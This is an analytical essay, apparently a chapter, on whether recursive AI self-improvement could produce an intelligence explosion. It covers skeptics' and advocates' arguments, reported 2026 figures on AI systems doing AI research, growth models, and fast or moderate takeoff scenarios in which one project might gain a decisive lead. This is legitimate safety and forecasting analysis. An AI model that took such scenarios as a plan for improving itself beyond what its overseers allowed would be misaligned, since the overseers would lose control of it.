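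Yampolskiy uses the Church–Turing thesis to argue that human-level intelligence is special because it reaches the level of a universal machine. According to the thesis, a simple abstract computer called a Turing machine can calculate anything a person could by following rules with unlimited time and paper, and the reverse. But an ordinary personal computer with unlimited memory would be universal in the same sense, and no personal computer has begun to improve itself for that reason. The thesis concerns what a machine could eventually calculate, not which machines can find a better learning algorithm in a useful amount of time.

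In his earlier work, Yampolskiy was more cautious. He wrote that nobody knows the minimum intelligence needed for recursive self-improvement. He wrote that human level might be too low, because people have access to their own source code, their DNA, and still do not understand how it produces their intelligence. He also did not rule out that a system below human level could improve itself.

This uncertainty matters less if the threshold is skill at AI research. A machine could be good enough at that to help build its successor but remain worse than most people at other things. If it acquired the skill gradually, doing more of the work each year, Walsh would be right that there is no single point to pass.

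### Doing a task and learning to do it better

Walsh's third argument is that advocates confuse the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve one's intelligence at that task. He directs it at the philosopher David Chalmers, who in 2010 gave one of the most careful versions of the argument for an intelligence explosion. As Yampolskiy summarises it, Chalmers reasons by induction:

1. There is a first system, AI<sub>0</sub>, that can design a slightly more capable system, AI<sub>1</sub>.
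2. An increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design further systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis.
3. AI<sub>1</sub> can therefore design AI<sub>2</sub>, which can design AI<sub>3</sub>, and after enough generations the result is a superintelligence.

On this thesis, a machine that was 10% more intelligent would also be 10% better at designing machines. If greater intelligence at other tasks did not make a system better at designing machines, the induction would fail at the second step, however capable the first system was. If the first system could not design AI<sub>1</sub> at all, the induction would not start.

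Chalmers writes that if people produce human-level AI by machine learning, "soon after we will be able to improve the learning algorithm" and so reach AI+, his name for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human. Walsh questions whether this is likely. He writes that progress in learning algorithms had been neither especially rapid nor easy, and that algorithms often stop improving at a task, whatever adjustments people make. He also sees no reason why a system that learns to understand texts or prove mathematical identities should be able to improve the algorithm by which it learned.

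These are answers to two different claims. Chalmers's "we" refers to people, so the slow progress of human researchers is an answer to that sentence. Whether an AI could improve its own learning algorithm is a separate question, but the induction depends on it because each system has to design the next.

Walsh's evidence is deep learning, which by 2016 had greatly improved speech recognition, computer vision and language processing. Most of the gains had come from larger data sets and deeper networks, and none of the systems had improved deep learning itself. The improvements to the algorithms had been "hard won" by human researchers. This was true, but a speech recogniser only turns sound into text. It cannot write a training program or run an experiment, so its failure to improve deep learning does not show what a system that could do those things would achieve.

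Walsh's other evidence comes from people. Without the adjustment that keeps the average IQ at 100, scores have risen slowly over the past century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. But raising one's own IQ is as slow and painful today as it was a hundred years ago. People get better at a single task much more easily than they get better at learning in general, and Walsh suggests that electronic brains may have the same trouble.

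The comparison is a good reason not to assume that intelligence includes the ability to increase itself. But people cannot edit their own brains, test the changes on a copy and undo them if the result is worse. Yampolskiy lists the ease of copying and editing software among the advantages an AI would have. Chalmers's induction also does not require an AI to change itself, because it can work on its successor instead. People could not raise their own IQ by much, but they have built machines that learn far better than those of a generation ago.

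### When the task is AI research

Walsh's distinction is hard to maintain when the task is AI research. Walsh quotes Good's remark that designing machines is an intellectual activity, but never considers a machine whose task is to improve machine learning. For such a machine, doing the task well means improving the way machines learn.

Yampolskiy similarly argues that a superintelligence is better than people in every domain, including computer science and AI research, so it will improve its own intelligence if that is possible. He adds that this possibility "remains a speculation", and for that reason calls Walsh's argument probably the strongest of the six. His reply also assumes that a superintelligence already exists, when the disagreement is about how a less capable machine could produce one. Starting from AGI instead fixes this problem, because AGI by definition can do AI research at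 least as well as a human researcher.

Part of Walsh's argument still holds after the repair. A real system might be excellent at many intellectual tasks, such as proving theorems, but poor at improving its own training. People can measure whether the two kinds of skill go together, and since 2025 AI companies have begun to do so.

### What AI systems contributed in 2026

A test that Anthropic repeats for each new model comes close to the case Walsh had in mind. According to Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, the company gives its model Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as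 fast. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

Claude is far better than people at this narrow task, which is part of building AI. But Claude's improvement was to make a small model train faster. An algorithm that learns more from the same data would be a more fundamental advance, and the test does not require one.

A second Anthropic experiment tested whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one, which matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. A method's score was the share it recovered of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. If these were 60% and 80%, for instance, a method that brought the strong model to 70% would have recovered half of the gap. In the experiment, two human researchers recovered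 about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents, which proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings, recovered 97%.

The agents used 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. If the two researchers each worked a 40-hour week, the agents spent ten times as long on the problem, so part of their advantage came from doing more work. People also chose the question and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. But the agents designed every experiment themselves, and in 2016 Walsh could point out that no deep learning system had done anything like this.

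OpenAI's figures cover everyday work instead of selected demonstrations. In its September report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Agents still needed a lot of help. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention.

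In November, OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which estimates how often agents complete researchers' tasks without human intervention. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Researchers had also changed what they delegated, so some of the improvement may reflect better choices of task. The percentages cover only delegated tasks, so they do not mean that agents did 46% of OpenAI's research.

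Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that required writing the code that runs a finished model for its users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes them as good at watching tests and shaky at writing core code. The gap supports the remaining part of Walsh's argument, because it shows that skill at one part of building AI does not guarantee skill at another. It gives less support to his suggestion that systems good at ordinary tasks may be unable to improve learning at all.

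The clearest reported case of an AI improving the training of other AIs is also the least documented. In the examples OpenAI sampled, its employees credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, The Rundown AI reports, they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. If that is accurate, an AI has contributed to the way a later AI learned. But "helped generate" could describe anything from suggesting the central idea to checking someone else's, and the employees were recalling their own work.

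### Assisting research and improving unaided

Anthropic has tried to measure how far AI is from doing such work alone. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt while people supervised. The measure uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the measured work but did none of it with full autonomy, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese report on the figures.

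Anthropic produced these numbers by listing about 15,000 tasks from internal records and grouping them by type. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each type of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level of automation. A model may misjudge how much of the work was its own, and nobody outside the company has repeated the measurement. The rise from February to August is too large for moderate errors to remove, but the 26% figure is less certain than it looks.

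Researchers from METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic's models were improving faster than before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers cannot check the estimate. The assessment suggests that AI's contribution to AI research has gone beyond producing more code, though whether such gains compound or fade is a separate question.

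The amount of code is a poor measure of productivity. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its own software, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When it polled 130 research staff in March, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with AI as without it, and the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

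OpenAI's September report states that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system or stop. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of the text that OpenAI's agents produced, though this understates the agents' role in planning a little, since a plan takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out. Anthropic likewise found large gaps between Claude and people in choosing goals. Something like Walsh's distinction has therefore reappeared within AI research, as the difference between carrying out an experiment and knowing which experiment is worth doing.

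Anthropic has evidence that this gap is narrowing. It collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and from the best model of April 2026 64% of the time. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, the result does not show that Claude's judgement is better than theirs. The improvement between models is more informative because they were all tested on the same moments, but it depends on Claude being a reliable judge.

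Anthropic also argues that judgement may matter less than it seems, because ideas as important as the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, arrive years apart. In between, most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude is good at. If this is right, AI could do most of the work of improving AI without ever having such an idea. It would still not be improving itself unaided, because someone would have to decide what to make larger and whether the result was worth keeping.

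As of late 2026, no company had reported a model that designed and trained its successor without people. Anthropic wrote in a June essay that "we are not there yet" and that this outcome is not inevitable. In May, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. Clark has seen more of the evidence than most outsiders, but he also has a stake in how capable people think the models are. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it published its essay.

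## Would self-improvement speed up or slow down?

AI systems now do part of the work of building better AI systems. Whether that leads to runaway progress depends on how much each improvement helps with the next one, and Walsh expected the help to shrink. He wrote that people who predict a singularity typically assume each generation of machines will be better than the last by a constant fraction. Most AI systems up to 2016 had instead improved quickly while there were easy gains, then became very hard to improve. Walsh thought this helped explain why many early AI researchers had been too optimistic.

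### Gains that shrink

A machine might improve itself infinitely many times and still never pass a certain level. In Walsh's example, each gain is half as large as the one before. If the machine starts at an intelligence of 1 and its first gain is 1/2, its level approaches

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 2

so it can never do better than double its original intelligence.

The limit of 2 depends on the size of the first gain, which Walsh doesn't state. If the first gain is *g* and each later gain is *q* times the one before, the limit is 1 + *g*/(1 − *q*). When *q* is 1/2, a first gain of 1/2 gives a limit of 2, but a first gain of 5 gives 11. If the first gain is 1/2 and the gains shrink by only a tenth each time, the limit is 6.

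Diminishing returns do not imply a ceiling, because gains can shrink forever without limiting the total. If the gains are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the machine eventually passes every level, although it needs more than 12,000 generations to reach level 10. Walsh wrote only that the overall change "could be bounded", which his example proves, but he gave no evidence that gains in AI shrink by a constant factor. It is also unclear what a doubling would mean. Walsh himself says that the shape of the growth depends on the scale. A machine at level 2 might be slightly cleverer than a person or far beyond anyone.

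Walsh takes another reason why self-improvement might slow down from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves. In 2011 they argued that the more deeply scientists study a natural system such as the mind, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. They called this the "complexity brake". Walsh concludes that even exponential improvement in AI might not be enough, because the problems a machine has to solve to become more intelligent may grow harder even faster.

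### One exponent

A simple equation shows what is in dispute. Let *I* be the machine's intelligence on some agreed scale, and suppose that its rate of improvement is a power of its present level:

d*I*/d*t* = *I*<sup>*p*</sup>

If *p* is 1, a machine that is twice as intelligent improves twice as fast, and growth is exponential. If *p* is 0.5, it improves only about 1.4 times as fast, and if *p* is 1.5, about 2.8 times as fast. Starting from *I* = 1, the equation gives these levels:

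| Time | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |

With *p* at 1.5, the level becomes infinite at *t* = 2. This is a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. Walsh pointed out that exponential growth never produces one. A singularity eventually occurs whenever *p* is above 1, and only then. The skeptics and the advocates could agree on everything else about self-improvement and still disagree about the outcome because they expected different values of *p*.

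Early measurements are a poor guide to *p*, since the three columns hardly differ at *t* = 0.5. The unit of time is also arbitrary. Because *t* = 2 might be two weeks or two centuries away, we could know that *p* is 1.5 and still not know whether people would have time to react. The equation has no ceiling for any *p*, whereas in Walsh's example the gains shrink to nothing as the machine's level approaches 2.

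Bostrom expresses the same question as a ratio. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, sets it out as follows:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the quality-weighted design effort that goes into improving the machine. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort the next unit of intelligence requires. Suppose that the effort grows in proportion to the machine's own intelligence, *I*. Then *p* is 1 if recalcitrance stays constant, and 0.5 if it rises as the square root of *I*. Bostrom also considers recalcitrance that falls as 1/*I*, so that every gain makes the next one easier. In that case *p* is 2 once the machine does nearly all the design work. In his example, the machine doubles its intelligence in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months, and becomes infinitely intelligent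 at 18 months.

Yudkowsky had asked a similar question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013): how much does a mind gain when it uses its intelligence to make itself more intelligent? Much of his evidence came from human evolution. Natural selection turned an ape-like ancestor's brain into a human one within a few million years, and he saw no sign that later improvements had been much harder to find than earlier ones. That is some evidence against sharply diminishing returns below the human level. But natural selection does not get better at designing brains as brains improve, so human evolution cannot show how strong the feedback would be in a machine that redesigns itself.

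### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad denies that machine intelligence would grow exponentially or faster for long enough to exceed human intelligence by orders of magnitude. Without calling this impossible, he considers it so unlikely at the outset that advocates need very strong evidence, which he thinks Chalmers and Bostrom have not supplied. Ordinary exponential growth would be too slow for most versions of the argument. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty.

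Rapid growth often stops, so a curve that fits past growth can be badly wrong about the future. World population grew so quickly during much of the twentieth century that a well-known model from 1960 predicted it would become infinite in 2026. In 2019 the United Nations expected it to level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad expects AI progress to slow down mainly because good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easily caught fish go first. Each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs approved by the US regulator in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, but growth in crop yields fell by 15%. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold from 1971 to 2014, and computer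 chips kept improving at a steady pace only because companies put far more into research.

These figures undermine Bostrom's evidence for falling recalcitrance. He imagines machines doubling in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, and says this would be roughly in line with history, but the effort was not constant. Thorstad also finds Chalmers's support for the proportionality thesis weak. This thesis claims that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing other systems. Chalmers points out that a fairly small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they designed. This is one observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. It is also not evidence about intelligence as such, because many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was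 without being able to design a computer.

A feedback loop could speed up even as ideas got harder to find, if the AI's ability to do research grew faster than the difficulty. Chips doubled in capacity about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, at one doubling every two years. The research effort needed to maintain that pace rose eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. If the chips had been doing the research, and twice the capacity had meant twice the research, the effort would have doubled 21 times when about four doublings were enough. On that assumption, progress would have accelerated. Thorstad is right that an AI would face harder problems just as people do, and he grants that it would cope better with the growing mass of knowledge.

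He has two reasons to doubt that it would. One is that bottlenecks limit how far progress can accelerate. If nine-tenths of a process becomes infinitely fast and the rest stays as slow as before, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. New hardware, for example, requires people to mine materials, build factories and generate power. But the limit may be high, since even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of progress into a year.

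The other reason is that large increases in computing power have produced only modest increases in performance. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, computing power grew exponentially while scores rose at best linearly. The number of transistors on the best circuits grew about 33 million times in fifty years, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. But Walsh's point about scales weakens this argument from Thorstad, a fellow skeptic. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 means about a hundred to one. A player whose rating rises linearly therefore has exponentially improving odds against a fixed opponent. Thorstad can fairly ask advocates which scale they mean, but linear growth on one scale does not show that progress is slow in any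 way that matters.

Thorstad's demand for very strong evidence is reasonable if the claim is that intelligence will quickly grow a thousandfold or more. It is a weaker objection to the claim that AI research will become several times faster for a few years. He distinguishes the singularity hypothesis from weaker economic claims, which he thinks "merit serious consideration".

### What the data on AI research show

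Building chip factories takes years, so much of the recent work is about whether better software could sustain an explosion without many more computers. The usual measure is the return to research effort, *r*. If doubling the effort doubles the efficiency of AI software, *r* is 1, and if it quadruples the efficiency, *r* is 2. Once AI does all the research, more efficient software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same machines, and they improve the software further. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. In the growth equation above, *r* is greater than 1 exactly when *p* is.

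The most useful estimates come from Ho and Whitfill's (2025) article for Epoch AI, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They measured research effort by counting published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language modelling, then compared the growth in papers with the growth in software efficiency. Their central estimates of *r* for the three fields lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the uncertainty is large, and the estimates together include values above and below 1.

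Papers are an imperfect measure because work in one field often benefits another. Language models, for example, use "residual connections", which researchers developed for recognising images. Ho and Whitfill tried a second method, based on what OpenAI put into its research from 2022 to 2025. The company's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software became about three times as efficient each year. Ho and Whitfill gave computing two-thirds of the weight and staff one-third. The resulting ratio of output to input is about 0.96, slightly below the threshold. This method leaves out university research, whose inputs have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's. Including it would raise the estimate.

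Both estimates ignore the fact that extra AI researchers would need computers for their experiments, and better software alone would not increase the number of computers. When Ho and Whitfill allow for this in a standard economic model, only the third of research that depends on labour benefits from the feedback. This divides every estimate of *r* by three, so the range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.4 to 0.6 and the explosion fades out.

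Much therefore depends on whether clever researchers can make up for a shortage of computers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that an explosion requires labour to be a good enough substitute for computing power, and AI to improve faster than new ideas become harder to find. In their baseline estimate, labour is a good substitute. However, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, write that the data suggest it is not if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, which would limit the usefulness of small experiments. But researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and might get better at it.

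Chan and colleagues, who include Horvitz and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, regard an explosion as possible and worth urgent preparation. They calculate that if *r* stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after AI had taken over all the research, and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The result depends heavily on the condition about bottlenecks, since Ho and Whitfill's correction for computing power would reverse it. Chan and colleagues discuss that possibility separately and call the evidence mixed.

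They also consider limits from data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that simply take time. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can get around this by generating their own attempts and learning from the ones that succeed. AI research also gives quick feedback, while biology depends more on slow and expensive experiments. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which fast enough automation overcomes the limits imposed by tasks that are hard to automate, but they say that nobody has good data on which tasks these will be.

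The economic models have weaknesses that adjusting *r* cannot fix. Economists developed them for economies in which the number of researchers and productivity grow by a few percent a year, not for a workforce that multiplies within a few years. Ho and Whitfill point out that the usual model allows unlimited progress almost at once if there are enough researchers, although in reality people would still have to wait for experiments to finish. Most versions also describe AI systems that become more numerous rather than more intelligent, yet infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would probably change very little. Ho and Whitfill suggest getting better evidence from experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much each discovers.

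### The acceleration at Anthropic

These estimates mostly come from years when people did nearly all the research. METR's assessment of Anthropic is more direct evidence, because AI was already doing a substantial share of the work there. METR concluded that Anthropic had probably been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

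This is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The score has been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the tests give figures from 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. The figure is 1.4 when models from every developer are included. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations for this lower figure, which are that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its competitors do.

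Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that it had observed no strong diminishing returns. If that is right, it is the best evidence so far against Walsh's argument as applied to the near future. But outsiders cannot judge how thorough the search for diminishing returns was because of Anthropic's redactions. One would also expect AI to help most with clear-cut tasks.

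Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling in the pace of progress implies a much larger speed-up for researchers. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and the quality of its software. If only software progress has sped up, it must be perhaps two to three times as fast to double progress overall. Software progress in turn depends on researchers and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' work must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

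Cotra's calculation includes the diminishing returns that Walsh and Thorstad describe, so something like a tenfold increase in research labour only doubles the rate of progress. Diminishing returns also mean that the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Progress will accelerate further only if better models increase that help quickly enough, and one doubling at one company over one year is too little evidence to show that they will.

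### The AI Futures Project's forecast

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, thinks the help will grow quickly. On 10 November 2026 it published a forecast by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The forecast is based more on METR's report than on any other single source. From that report, they estimate that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, which is about 80% of the way from 1 to 1.9. That is five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

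All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They mean the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI, even if those researchers were the best in the world. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, then gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

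The November forecast draws on several methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent rise in AI's "research taste", or judgement about what to try, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the extra research speed-up that comes with each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
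| Extending the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Running the group's own model, keeping only the cases that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is less impressive than it looks, because the methods share much of their evidence. If METR's figure of about two or Anthropic's figures on automation are wrong, several dates move together. The February date is also doubtful because, before METR's report, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November. Either something unlikely happened or the model was wrong, and if it was wrong, selecting the cases that fit may not correct it. Lifland and colleagues say they could not reach strong conclusions about the cause, and that they published quickly and may have made mistakes. The February date moves later when they also require the model to match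 an estimate of a 1.2-fold acceleration in May.

The forecast shows how much the evidence changed the minds of people who follow it closely. But it covers only the next year or so, and most of the methods simply extend a recent trend. Thorstad's example of population growth illustrates the problem with this approach, because growth really was steep in 1960 but was still a poor predictor of what came next.

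### From acceleration to a takeoff in days

The evidence from Anthropic supports the claim that AI research is already accelerating, and the estimates of *r* leave open whether it could accelerate much further. Neither is evidence for a takeoff in days. At twice the earlier pace, a company does two years' work in one. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) guess that a software explosion would have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into less than one. Making a year's progress in a single day would require a 365-fold increase in pace. That is possible only if less than 0.3% of the work stays at its old speed, because that part alone would otherwise take more than a day.

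The time each round of improvement takes is another limit. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord calls this time the generation time. He describes an old model in which computers do the research that makes computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the second takes one, and the third takes six months. Since 2 + 1 + 1/2 + ... adds up to 4, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The series is the same as Walsh's, except that the time halves instead of the gain. Ord proves that a true singularity requires the gains to add up without limit and the generation times to shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. A minimum generation time would therefore rule out a singularity, however large the gains.

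Growth can still be extremely fast without one. Suppose that in each generation a machine's level increases by the square of its present level. Starting from 1, it would reach 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million after five generations. If each generation took three months, this would take 15 months. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can now take three months or more, so a takeoff in days would need a way to improve AI without long training runs. An AI might adjust its existing model after training, or rewrite the software through which it uses tools. Both methods are in use, but nobody knows how far they can go before a company has to train a new model.

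One argument for a more sudden jump is that when AI first becomes as good as expert researchers, a leading company may already own enough computers to run the equivalent of millions of them, if each costs about as much to run as present systems do. This resembles the computing overhang that Muehlhauser and Bostrom described. Research labour could then grow enormously within days. But the new researchers would be using the same computers for their experiments and would have to wait for the results, so AI's abilities would not necessarily increase as suddenly as the number of researchers.

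An advocate can accept all this, because Bostrom also describes a moderate takeoff lasting months or years. Thorstad reports that Bostrom thought a single project might gain a decisive lead in that case too. Walsh's argument and the limits on generation time are strong reasons to doubt a fast takeoff, but skeptics need evidence that returns will diminish soon to argue against a moderate one. METR had found no strong sign of that by October 2026.

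## Do the laws of computation and physics limit machine intelligence?

Some of the skeptics appealed to limits that would hold for any machine. In *Rise of Concerns About AI*, Dietterich and Horvitz based their doubts about a chain reaction of self-improvement on computational complexity, the study of how fast the work needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets bigger. They made the point in one sentence, citing "our current understandings" of how complexity limits algorithms for learning and reasoning, but named no theorem. They acknowledged that nobody had explored the question formally in any depth, and they still left room for large jumps in ability.

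Walsh gave a fuller version a few months later. He argued both from computational complexity and from limits in general, including physical ones.

### Problems that outgrow any machine

A lock with *n* switches, each up or down, has 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations. If only one opens it and a wrong combination gives no hint about the right one, even a genius may have to try them all. A machine that tries a billion a second can try every combination of 30 switches in about a second, 40 in 18 minutes, 50 in 13 days and 60 in 37 years. A machine a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more switches in the same time, because 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. If the work grew as *n*<sup>2</sup> instead, the faster machine could handle problems about 32 times as large.

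This is why Walsh writes that even exponential improvements are "no match for computational complexity". A machine that doubles its speed every year can handle only one more switch each year. For some methods, the work grows even faster. There are 1 × 2 × 3 × ... × *n* orders in which to visit *n* cities, so trying every order takes 21 times as long for 21 cities as for 20. The machine would need more than four years of doubling to handle the extra city in the same time.

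Greater speed does not make undecidable problems solvable. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell correctly, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Yampolskiy replies that a machine could be superintelligent without solving such problems, since there are plenty of solvable ones at every level of difficulty. Self-improvement does not require solving them either, because a machine designing its successor needs only to find one program that does better than it does, not a method for judging every possible program.

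Yampolskiy is less convincing when he suggests that quantum computers could avoid most of the limits of complexity. An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one, given enough time, so undecidable problems stay undecidable. If the lock were a piece of software, a quantum search would take roughly 2<sup>*n*/2</sup> steps. That doubles the number of switches the search can handle, but the number of steps still grows exponentially.

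Walsh acknowledged that much of complexity theory concerns the worst case, and that much of AI consists of heuristics, rules of thumb that usually work but are not guaranteed to. He argued that heuristics have limits too, and that a superhuman intelligence will still face problems it cannot solve well, or even approximately.

### From hard problems to weak machines

These limits apply to people too. A person cannot open the 60-switch lock either, so we cannot infer from the existence of hard problems how far a machine could surpass us. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the writer gwern, who commented on Kruel's post, sets out what else the argument requires. Most of the tasks that matter must be hard in the technical sense, and even the best agent must be able to solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals, earn only slightly more by solving them, and gain little from those earnings in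 the long run. gwern considers each step questionable or false.

The usual example of a hard problem is finding the shortest tour of a set of cities. In the worst case it is intractable for any realistic number of cities. Yet gwern reports that people have found the exact shortest tour for as many as 85,900 cities, and by 2007 had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible, which is less than five extra kilometres on a journey of 10,000.

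Dietterich and Horvitz specifically named learning, which is a similar case. Finding the best possible settings for a deep neural network is on gwern's list of problems that are hard in the worst case, but companies train very large networks anyway because good settings are enough. However, for some problems, computer scientists have proved that even a rough approximation is as hard to find as the best answer. The reply therefore depends on how many useful tasks resemble the tour, which Walsh and gwern both leave open.

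Sometimes an agent can avoid the hard problem. The difficulty of breaking a code is a real limit, but it often doesn't determine whether a secret is safe. As an example, gwern cites the US National Security Agency, which, according to the documents that Edward Snowden leaked, seldom needed to defeat the mathematics behind encryption. It intercepted computers in the mail and planted bugs in them, stole keys, and tapped cables that carried unencrypted data.

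Machines can also differ greatly in speed even when the same theorem applies to all of them. Complexity theory ignores constant factors, such as whether a step takes a second or a billionth of a second. It is also little help in judging how much an advantage matters. gwern compares the chess player Magnus Carlsen, whose rating peaked at about 2882, with Komodo, a leading program of 2016, rated 3358. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94% per game. If we ignore draws and treat this as its chance of winning, Komodo would win a five-game match 99.8% of the time.

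That is a large advantage per game, but a much smaller one can also add up over many games. A player who wins 55% of games would win a match of 101 games about 84% of the time, and one of 1,001 games about 99.9% of the time. This calculation applies to many separate contests that all count equally. It is a much weaker guide to a single conflict in which one side starts with far more resources.

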